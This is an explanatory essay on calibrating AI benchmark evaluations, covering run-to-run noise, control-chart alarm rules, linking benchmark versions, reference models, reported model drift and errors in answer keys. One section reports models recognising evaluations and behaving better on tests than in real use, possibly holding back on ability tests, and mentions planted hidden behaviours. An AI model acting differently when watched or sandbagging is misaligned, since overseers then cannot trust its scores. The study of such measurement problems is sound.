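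The 6-point difference can't be used to correct other models' scores, because Anthropic found effects in the same direction but of different sizes in other Claude models. The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Buchanan and colleagues report another such measurement from Z.ai, in which repairing only the task environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.4% to 57.9%.

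The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. It ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach.

### How many runs a check needs

A model rarely gets the same score twice. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent attempts from ten runs of each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. The standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

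This variation remains even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The serving software divides up its arithmetic differently depending on the hardware and the number of requests it is handling, so rounding errors differ slightly and occasionally change which token is most probable. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One run then looked for the relevant code in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. With the minimal scaffold, this model's scores varied more at temperature 0 than at 0.6.

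Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.12 points, and 95% of chance differences are smaller than 1.96 × 2.12 = 4.2 points. An evaluator with one old run and one new one should not treat a smaller difference as evidence of a change. Even if the score had really shifted by 4.2 points, the measured difference would exceed this threshold only half the time.

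Averaging several runs reduces the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues give the number needed on each side as

n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the shift to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power). For a 2-point shift, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.5625 = 8.8, so the evaluator needs nine runs before the change and nine after.

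The evaluator doesn't have to rerun the reference model on the old harness before every change. If there is already a long record of such runs, their average has almost no noise and the factor of 2 drops out.

| Shift to detect | Runs on each side | New runs needed with a very long record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 18 |
| 2 points | 9 | 5 |
| 5 points | 2 | 1 |

These runs take a lot of computing time. The 80 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues did on their own hardware took about 3,500 GPU hours, or 44 hours each, so nine would take about 400 hours. Using fewer tasks takes less time but gives noisier scores. Liu and Han calculate that a single pair of runs on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

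An evaluator who doesn't know the reference model's standard deviation can estimate the noise from the two runs. Liu and Han count flips, the tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. If the harness has not changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way. With F flips among N tasks, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about √F / N. For 60 flips among 500 tasks that is 1.5 points, so a difference of more than 3.0 points suggests a real change. Tasks that the model always solves or never solves add no noise, so a consistent model makes a better reference.

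### Alarm limits for repeated checks

Many faults appear when nobody has deliberately changed the harness, so the evaluator may want to run the reference every night or every week. Medical laboratories have the same problem, so they measure a control, a stable material with a known typical result, alongside each batch of patients' samples. According to Medical Algorithms, a laboratory first measures the control on at least 20 different days to find its mean and standard deviation. Staff then plot each new result on a Levey–Jennings chart, which has lines at the mean and at one, two and three standard deviations above and below it.

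The simplest alarm goes off when a result is more than two standard deviations from the mean. According to the World Health Organization's *Westgard Multirule System*, 4.5% of correct results fall outside those limits. The clinical chemist James Westgard calculates in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* that with two controls in each batch, about 9% of good batches set off the alarm. At that rate, a nightly check would give a false alarm about every 11 nights, and people would soon ignore it. Limits at three standard deviations cut false alarms to about 1% but miss more real errors.

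Westgard treats the two-standard-deviation limit as a warning and rejects a batch only if it breaks one of five stricter rules. The table applies these rules to DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, which averaged 34.4% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Rule | Reject when | For this reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One result is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean | Below 29.9% or above 38.9% |
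| 2-2s | Two results in a row are beyond the same 2-standard-deviation limit | Two below 31.4%, or two above 37.4% |
| R-4s | In one batch, one control is beyond +2 and another beyond −2 | Needs a second result in the same check |
| 4-1s | Four results in a row are beyond the same 1-standard-deviation limit | Four below 32.9%, or four above 35.9% |
| 10x | Ten results in a row are on the same side of the mean | Ten below 34.4%, or ten above |

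The rules that use several results are meant to catch small, lasting shifts. If a fault lowered this model's true average by 2 points, a single run would fall below 29.9% only about 5% of the time, so detecting the fault would take about 21 runs with the first rule alone and about 14 with the 4-1s rule alone. Using all the rules together is faster, but still slow for a 2-point shift. After a planned change to the harness, a batch of runs with the sample size calculated in advance is a better check. The chart is useful for detecting unexpected faults.

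Moonshot's 73% limit for K2 Thinking works like a one-sided control limit, though the company chose it by judgement. The lowest score in its own repeated runs was 75.81%, well above the limit. A deployment that scored 74% ten times in a row would pass every time, but the 10x rule would reject it. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, adapted from the same check, applies the 73% limit to half as many requests, which makes chance variation about 1.4 times as large.

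When a control breaks a rule, the WHO procedure is to stop testing, withhold results, find and correct the cause, and repeat both the controls and the patients' samples. The equivalent for a harness is to hold back new scores and recheck those produced since the last good reference run. The evaluator can recheck them only if they have kept the recordings or can afford to run the models again.

### Linking two versions of a benchmark

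When an evaluator knows that the harness has changed, running the same agents on both versions can show how old scores compare with new ones. The most careful comparison changes only the software. When Shi and colleagues moved more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor, contributors ran the same agent and model several times on the original benchmark and on the Harbor copy, then compared the averages. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, three runs on each side would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.4 points, so smaller differences could easily go unnoticed.

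Changing the harness and the tasks at the same time makes a change in results harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect. METR re-estimated 14 models, but it also increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. We can't tell from those two figures how much of the 11% rise came from the new harness and how much from the new tasks.

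The repaired Terminal-Bench offers a larger set of links. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both version 2.0 and version 2.1 and fitted a straight line to the scores:

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 · score on 2.0

The line converts a score of 50% on the old version to 54.1% on the new one. This looks like a calibration with 19 buffers. The agents' order hardly changed, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 means that two rankings agree exactly.

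Some agents were far from the line, however. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above it and climbed three places, with a total gain of 12.1 points according to the Terminal-Bench release announcement. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored below the line. The two weakest agents, both under 40% on the old version, lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard tasks. Other repairs removed credit for wrong answers.

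An evaluator who linked the versions using only Claude Code with Opus 4.6 would have added 12 points to every old score, while one who used either of the weakest agents would have subtracted points. Even the line fitted to all 19 agents could be off by 7 points for a new agent. That is accurate enough to show that the old ranking mostly holds, but getting an accurate version 2.1 score for an agent requires running it on version 2.1.

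Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown whether old results are still valid. If the first number changes, the tasks or the agents' resources have changed, and everyone must rerun the benchmark. If the second changes, only the grading has changed, and the evaluator can regrade recorded attempts. If only the third changes, old results still count. The same rules apply to a frozen model's recorded score.

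### One weak reference and one strong one

With a single reference model, two errors can cancel. Suppose a faulty update makes a grader reject 10% of right answers and accept 10% of wrong ones. A reference model with a true score of 50% loses 5 points and gains 5, so its score stays at 50% and the check passes. A weak model with a true score of 20% rises to 26%, and a strong one at 80% falls to 74%. Running both exposes the fault, and the opposite shifts in their scores point to the grader. Medical laboratories usually run one low and one high control, partly for the same reason that a technician uses two buffers.

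Because this fault affects all right answers in the same way and all wrong answers in the same way, a line through the two readings would also correct other models' scores. Real changes can differ greatly from that pattern, as the 19 agents on Terminal-Bench show, so two references are better for finding faults than for correcting scores.

Neither reference should score too close to 0 or 100%. Kimi's 98.4% on AIME 2025 is a poor working point for most purposes. A fault that leaks answers or loosens the grading could raise it by at most 1.6 points. The score also responds weakly to small losses of ability. Suppose that the chance P of solving a problem follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve common in educational testing:

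P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here x is the model's ability minus the problem's difficulty. The steepness of this curve is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only 0.016 at 98.4%. The same small loss of ability therefore lowers the score about 16 times less at 98.4%. Chance variation is only four times smaller, so detecting the loss would take about 16 times as many runs. A pH electrode has a similar problem in strongly alkaline solutions.

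A high reference score makes it easier to detect faults that ruin answers outright. Moonshot averages 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, or 960 attempts in all. If a fault in the serving software ruined 5% of answers at random, a score of 98.4% would fall by 4.9 points, and its standard deviation is at most 0.4 points. A score of 50% would fall by only 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points. Moonshot's choice makes sense for finding faults that ruin long answers, but it is much less suitable for detecting rounded weights that make the model reason slightly worse.

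Two reference models with well-chosen scores can still fail to reveal a fault that affects only certain models. Liu and Han ran several models with three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. Replacing the mini-SWE-agent scaffold with OpenCode lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 9.2 points on 445 software repairs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 1.8 points, and Claude Opus 5.5's score hardly changed. OpenCode does not continue responses that reach the limit on output length, and Qwen's losses were associated with such responses. An evaluator who had checked the new scaffold with DeepSeek and Claude would have approved it and then reported a misleading score for Qwen.

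Speed can cause the same problem. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Codex than with Terminus-2 under the standard time limits. Most of the gap disappeared when the limits were up to 32 times as long, so Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower. A fast reference agent's score might not change if someone shortened the time limit. An evaluator who plans to test slow models that write at length needs at least one such model as a reference.

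## In what sense model capabilities change between measurements

Companies keep updating the models they serve, so an evaluator who tests the same product twice may be testing two different models. This suggests a simple argument against calibrating evaluations at all:

1. A buffer can calibrate a pH meter because its pH stays the same between measurements.
2. A model's capabilities change between measurements.
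3. Calibration therefore can't anchor AI evaluations.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 1 is about the reference and premise 2 is about the sample. Water samples change too. The pH of a river can rise on a sunny day as algae take up carbon dioxide. A technician who reads 7.4 in the morning and 7.9 in the afternoon needs to know whether the river or the probe has changed, and can find out by checking the probe in the buffers. Meters are useful largely because samples change, since a river with a constant pH would need only one careful measurement.

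The argument needs another premise, perhaps that anything that could serve as a buffer also changes, or that a model has no definite capability for a score to measure correctly or incorrectly. Stored solutions, marked answers and weights on an evaluator's own disk don't change by themselves. But people say that a model has changed when a company has replaced it, when the same weights score differently under other conditions, and when it behaves differently because it recognises a test. The argument is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

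### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023 and for a while offered both the March and June versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the two versions the same questions. One task in the paper's first draft was to say whether a number is prime. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

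All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, and tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so the apparent drop in accuracy was mostly a switch from one guess to the other. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composites of their own, the drop shrank to 33 points.

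| Questions | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 random composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites with no factor below 30 | Near 50% | Near 50% |

The last row follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that each version gave the same answer for nearly every number. They had left out composites with small factors to rule out shortcuts. About 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have a factor below 30, so a model that tries a few small divisors and otherwise answers "prime" would do well on the second set and badly on the third. That is probably why the March version scored 84% on the second set and seemed to be guessing on the third. When asked about 19997, it listed the possible divisors up to 139 and declared the number prime without showing any of the divisions.

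The later version did respond differently to the prompt's request for step-by-step reasoning, though. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638. Without that request, accuracy was 59.6% for the earlier version and 51.0% for the later one. The revised study also includes a task whose results can't be explained by guessing "prime" or "composite", which is counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) Accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the request for steps, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it.

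Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by distinguishing a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from months of expensive pre-training, which the company doesn't repeat, while cheap and frequent fine-tuning affects which capabilities the model displays. On this view, the June version could still write out its steps but had stopped doing so. The happy-number results fit this explanation, although a proper test would be to find a prompt that restores the steps and see whether the score recovers too. In later lecture slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ask whether such a score measures "something intrinsic to the model" or is an artefact of the prompt.

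Some of the other changes came from answer extraction. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, and the program that submitted the code didn't remove them. When the researchers removed everything but the code, the score rose from 52% to 70%. Answer extraction may also have exaggerated the improvement of an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia, whose score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one of the March failures, the model had found the right answer but had not written it in the format the agent program expected.

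A reference could have caught the formatting fault. A known correct solution wrapped in the same marks would have failed, and no version of GPT-4 could have caused that failure. The bad choice of questions in the prime number test would have been harder to catch. A script that always answers "prime" would have exposed it by scoring 100% on the first set, but someone would have had to think of running the script.

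None of this supports the argument against calibration. OpenAI had changed the sample, in this case the model, and the dispute was about how much of the difference in scores came from that change. The dispute could be partly settled because OpenAI still served both versions and the researchers had published their prompts and responses, much as a chemist can settle a dispute about last month's river water if someone kept a bottle of it.

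Chen, Zaharia and Zou also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. The March version gave different answers on 2.8% of questions and the June version on 7.0%, while 27% of answers changed between versions. Few later studies are as careful about variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several and finds that none states its resolution, the smallest change it could have detected. In one of them, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's programming interface (API), and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A reversal is a large effect, but without the resolution a reader can't tell how often two tests of an unchanged model would differ as much.

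### Postmortems and daily trackers

Users often complain that a model has got worse, and companies have published several investigations of these complaints since 2025. Most of the faults they found involved no change to the model's weights.

Three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. In a postmortem quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load and admitted that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes readers who saw this as part of the difficulty.

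OpenAI looked into complaints about Codex, its coding agent, a few weeks later. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small causes and no single large one. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. A bug in how the software chose words made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More users were also having conversations so long that Codex had to replace them with a summary, which makes it less accurate each time. Longer conversations can therefore worsen the average user's results even when the model and software stay the same.

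The most detailed account is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code, its coding agent:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the program sometimes seemed to freeze. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
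- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. It removed the instruction four days later.

Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. The company had tested the length limits for weeks without seeing a decline, but when it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. The idle-session bug would be even harder to catch, since few benchmarks leave an agent idle for an hour in the middle of a task.

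The API was unaffected throughout. An evaluator testing Claude through the API with a perfectly calibrated harness could have correctly reported no change, while users of Claude Code were right that it had got worse. When a claim is about a product, the reference has to run outside that product. An older Claude model run as a reference inside Claude Code would also have scored lower, and the evaluator might have subtracted the decline that users were complaining about.

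Independent trackers try to spot such changes by testing models on a schedule. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes one that covers 26 models. It runs seven coding tasks seven times each every four hours, longer reasoning and tool-use tests every day, and two short probes every hour to catch a sudden collapse. To find slower declines it uses the Page–Hinkley test, one of a family of methods that add up small shortfalls. In simplified form:

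Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + m − xₜ − d)

Here xₜ is the day's score, m is the long-run average and d is a small allowance for noise. An alarm goes off when the sum S passes a limit. Suppose m is 94, d is 1 and the limit is 10. One bad day at 88 adds 5 to the sum, and each normal day afterwards subtracts 1. A lasting fall to 91 adds 2 every day and sets off the alarm on the sixth day.

On 13 November 2026 the tracker reported no sustained decline for Claude Opus 5, which scored 94 ± 2.3. But even replacing it with an older model might not have produced a clear decline. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91 on the same tests, so if Anthropic had quietly served it instead of Opus 5, the score would have dropped by only about three points. A tracker with fewer tasks would be less able to detect such a drop. With 50 tasks run once a day and about half of them solved, chance alone can give the daily score a standard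 deviation of up to seven points.

The tracker has a rough substitute for a buffer, because all 26 models get the same tasks. If most of their scores fell on the same day, the cause would far more likely be a fault in the tracker than simultaneous changes at several companies. But providers can change these models at any time, so a slow drift in the tests could go unnoticed or look like a change in the models. A few models with stored weights, run on the tracker's own machines, would be a better control.

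### The same weights under different conditions

A model's score can vary even when its weights don't change. Time limits are the clearest example. In Buchanan and colleagues' runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, though the models also differed between the agent programs.

Giving agents up to 32 times as long closed most of the gap between Codex and Terminus-2 on GPT-5.4 and cut the gap on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. The limit can also change how models rank. GLM 5.1 solved many tasks quickly, while GPT-5.4 needed more tokens to reach a similarly high total, so a short limit favours GLM 5.1.

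The gains did not continue indefinitely. At the longest limit, few attempts still ran out of time, except those by the small models, and some tasks remained unsolved. The score at that limit still depends on the agent program, so it does not measure the model's capability alone. Scores at shorter limits also matter, since a user with a ten-minute deadline will care more about what the model can do in ten minutes.

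The agent program can affect a model's score more than time does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in November 2026, scored 100% on it with an adapted setup. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

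Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% on the adapted setup and 62.7% on the standard one. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, as Willison explains. Without this, the model presumably has to rework some of what it had already understood about a game. More computing doesn't explain the higher score. The adapted run cost about $19,000 and the standard run $26,000, and the standard run used the maximum reasoning effort while the adapted run used a lower setting, according to EconoTimes (2026).

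| Setup | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | 70.3% | 7.6 points |
| Adapted | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 points |

So even the estimate of how much OpenAI improved the model differs between the two setups, though the adapted setup had almost no room left to show an improvement.

A model's capability can be treated as a function of the weights, the agent program, the time limit and the other conditions, just as chemists treat pH as a function of temperature. The phosphate buffer has a slightly lower pH when it is warm, so chemists state the temperature with the result. This is a reply to the better version of the argument against calibration, which is that if a model scores 70% or 100% depending on the setup, there may be no true value for a calibrated harness to find. Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores can be correct. The standard score is more useful for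 comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and the adapted score is more useful for predicting how well the model will perform for a customer with that setup.

A model's score depends on test conditions in a much less convenient way than a buffer's pH depends on temperature. Temperature is a single number, so a chemist can interpolate between the values in the buffer's table. An evaluator can't interpolate between agent programs such as Codex and Terminus-2, because they aren't points on a numerical scale. There is also no table of how a model's score changes with each condition, so the evaluator has to measure the change or keep the conditions the same.

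For a reference model, it is enough to keep the test conditions the same. Its score needs to be stable only under those conditions, just as a buffer needs a known pH only at the temperature of the beaker. If someone accidentally halves the time limit, the evaluator wants the reference's score to change, because the change reveals the mistake.

### Separating the model's change from the harness's

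Suppose an evaluator tests a hosted model and a frozen model in March and again in June. The harness has had several updates in between, and the provider may have changed the hosted model.

| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 62 | 58 | −4 |
| Hosted model | 71 | 66 | −5 |
| Hosted minus frozen | 9 | 8 | −1 |

The frozen model hasn't changed, so its 4-point fall must come from the harness. If the harness also lowered the hosted model's score by 4 points, only 1 point of that model's 5-point decline comes from a change in the model itself. Economists use the same subtraction, called difference in differences, to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing a region that adopted it with one that didn't.

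The result depends on the assumption that the harness change moved both models' scores equally, but other assumptions are also reasonable. A stricter grader might reject the same share of each model's right answers, 4/62 or 6.5%, in which case the hosted model should have fallen to 66.4. Or the tasks might all have become slightly harder. On a logistic curve that treats the tasks as equally difficult, the same increase in difficulty lowers the stronger model's score by less. The new harness might also have a shorter time limit, which could lower the hosted model's score by more if that model is slow.

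| Effect of the harness change | Hosted model's expected score in June | Left over for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 4 points from both | 67.0 | −1.0 |
| Rejects 6.5% of right answers from both | 66.4 | −0.4 |
| Makes every task slightly harder | 67.5 | −1.5 |
| Shortens the time limit, costing the hosted model 8 points | 63.0 | +3.0 |

The first three agree fairly well because the two models' scores are close together, which is a reason to choose a reference near the expected result. The last has the opposite sign, and no formula could have prevented that. The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 would violate the assumption just as badly, because they raised one agent's score by 12 points and lowered the scores of the weakest agents.

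Noise adds further uncertainty. If each score comes from one run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the four errors combine to 1.5 × √4 = 3.0 points, and the 95% interval for the estimated decline is 1 ± 5.9 points. Detecting a real 1-point change with 80% probability would take about 71 runs for each of the four scores. The evaluator can add runs for June, and for the frozen model on the old harness if a copy of that harness exists. But nobody can add March runs of the hosted model once the provider has replaced it, and a single March run leaves an uncertainty of ± 2.9 points however many other runs are added.

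Keeping a copy of the old harness helps much more than a better formula. In June the evaluator can run the current hosted model on both versions. If it scores 69 on the old harness and 66 on the new one, the harness change lowered its score by 3 points, and the other 2 points, from 71 to 69, are the model's own decline. The evaluator no longer has to assume that the harness change affects both models equally. The frozen model is still needed to check that the old harness works as it did in March. It should score about 62 on that harness. If it scores 59, something the old copy relies on, such as a website or the serving software, has probably changed.

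When only the grader has changed, the evaluator can regrade the March recordings. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did something similar when they removed the formatting marks from GPT-4's code and rescored it.

### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). A model that detects a test may behave differently in it, which would make the score a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions, but a model could also hold back on a test of ability.

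Recognition can change a score even when the model's conduct has not changed in either setting. Suppose a model stays within its permissions in 98% of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 90% of those it takes to be real. If it recognises 60% of the test items, its score is

0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 90 = 94.8%

If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of the items, the score rises to 97.2%. The company could report an improvement of 2.4 points, although the model would still exceed its permissions in 10% of users' real tasks.

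None of the references described so far would reveal this. A scripted submission does the same thing whether or not the task looks like a test. Marked answers check only the grader, which may have graded every response correctly. A frozen model would get the same score both times because it recognises the same items. The subtraction in the previous example would then credit the whole 2.4 points to the new model. Adding reference items with known answers doesn't help if the model treats them, unlike real tasks, as tests. Clinical chemists have a similar problem when control materials don't behave like patients' samples, but they can compare the two by measuring both with a second method. Here the second method would have to observe the model in ordinary use, or in tests the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

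*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Zanbaghi and colleagues (2025), who planted secret behaviours in models and detected them from changes in the models' answers to a fixed set of questions. This works when the hidden behaviour also alters those answers, but a model that behaves differently only outside tests would give the expected answers every time.

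For this kind of change, the argument against calibration is largely right. Even when the harness gives the expected result on every reference, a model's test score can misstate its performance on the tasks that matter. An evaluator can roughly estimate the error by grading a random sample of recordings from real use and comparing the results with the test score. This requires access to the recordings, which outside evaluators rarely have, and people to grade them, because real tasks have no answer key.

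## How reference items get their known values and lose them

A buffer has one known value, its pH, but a benchmark item can have two, its correct answer and its difficulty. The grader needs the correct answer to mark a response, and an evaluator needs the difficulty to compare models that answered different items. An item can lose one value and keep the other. If someone posts the solution to a hard problem online, the correct answer stays the same, but the problem is no longer hard for a model that has read the post.

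### Where answer keys come from

Specialists wrote the answers for FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that most contributors to Tier 4, the hardest part, were professors or postdoctoral researchers. Each spent some weeks on a small research project, then condensed the result into a problem whose answer a program can check. For software tasks, the answer key is usually a set of tests that the submitted code must pass.

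A benchmark doesn't need to store the answer to a problem if a machine can check the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give models 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model succeeds by writing a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean accepts. But Lean checks the proof only against a formal statement, and a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems. Benchmark designers can make this comparison once per problem, before any model attempts it.

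Answer keys written by experts contain more errors than the experts expect. OpenAI noticed errors in FrontierMath during its own testing. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems and had mathematicians check them. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After the human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the 350 problems; 135 were corrected and 12 were removed.

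In Tier 4, the audit corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%. Nobody would have noticed this ceiling while the best models scored 13%, because problems with wrong keys and problems that are too hard are both scored as failures. The errors became visible as the models improved.

Audits of other benchmarks mostly start from items that look suspicious, which makes their error rates easy to misread. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged a cybersecurity question whenever at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. In a check of about 1,000 flagged questions, the key was still right in 65.4% and wrong in 23.8%.

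Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, got much better results by taking the models' ability into account. Stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones if it is right, and less often if it is wrong. They collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks and fitted two curves to each item. In one, the chance of matching the key rises towards 1 as ability increases, and in the other it falls towards 0. They flagged the items that the falling curve fitted better.

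| Audit | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | Errors in 42% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | All 89 tasks | Defects in 31% |
| Cybersecurity questions | About 1,000 that most models answered differently from the key | Key wrong in 23.8% |
| Land and Bikel, strongest 200 flags | 200 of 19,164 items | Key wrong in 95% |
| Land and Bikel, all flags | 874 of 19,164 items | Key wrong, or no single best answer, in 81% |

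Among the items that Land and Bikel did not flag, 3% were also faulty. By these figures, about 6.6% of all the items were faulty, and the method missed roughly four in ten of them. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4, drawing on several strong models' judgments, to decide which keys were wrong, so a mistake that strong models share would count as an error in the key.

Many of the wrong answers came from older datasets. A mistake in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, can reappear in later benchmarks and in many generated versions of the question. Other wrong answers came from the rules used to build a benchmark. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the supposedly better response said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

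Some items have no correct answer. Physicians who checked a set of medical calculations for *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) confirmed errors in the key, and some of the questions turned out to be unanswerable. The study suggests keeping these questions and changing their key to "not available". This makes the key correct, but the item then tests whether a model abstains when it should, rather than the ability it was written to test.

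### When the model is right and the key is wrong

TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 theoretical physics problems, and a model found errors in its answer key. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it. One problem moves a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

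The same formula can be written in many equivalent ways, so a program may not recognise a correct one. A model grader would have introduced errors of its own. The researchers therefore gave the agents numerical values to put into their formulas and compared the results with the answer key.

GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong. They then looked at them more closely and consulted the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the contributors had corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

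With a pH meter, a surprising reading from a river may lead the technician to suspect the buffer, but it can't show what the buffer's pH should be. That value comes from a chain of more exact measurements that don't involve the river. In TheoPhysEval, the key and the model's answer are both results of calculations, and a physicist can check either one. The key is only as reliable as the argument behind it, whoever produced that argument first. Astra's answers led the contributors to recheck the key, but the new key rests on the contributors' corrected solutions.

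Checking only the problems where the model and the answer key disagree favours the model. Suppose a key for 50 problems has 4 errors. The model gets 43 of the 46 correctly keyed problems right. On the other 4, it answers 3 correctly and makes the same mistake as the expert on the last, so its true score is 46. Its raw score is 44, because the grader rejects the 3 right answers and accepts the wrong one. The experts then review the 6 disagreements and correct 3 entries in the key, which raises the score to 47. They don't recheck the last faulty entry, because the model's answer matches it.

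Shared mistakes are a real possibility here, since some contributors used AI tools to help solve their own problems. Rechecking a random sample of the answers that matched the key would show how common such mistakes are, but it would take about as much expert time per problem as the corrections did.

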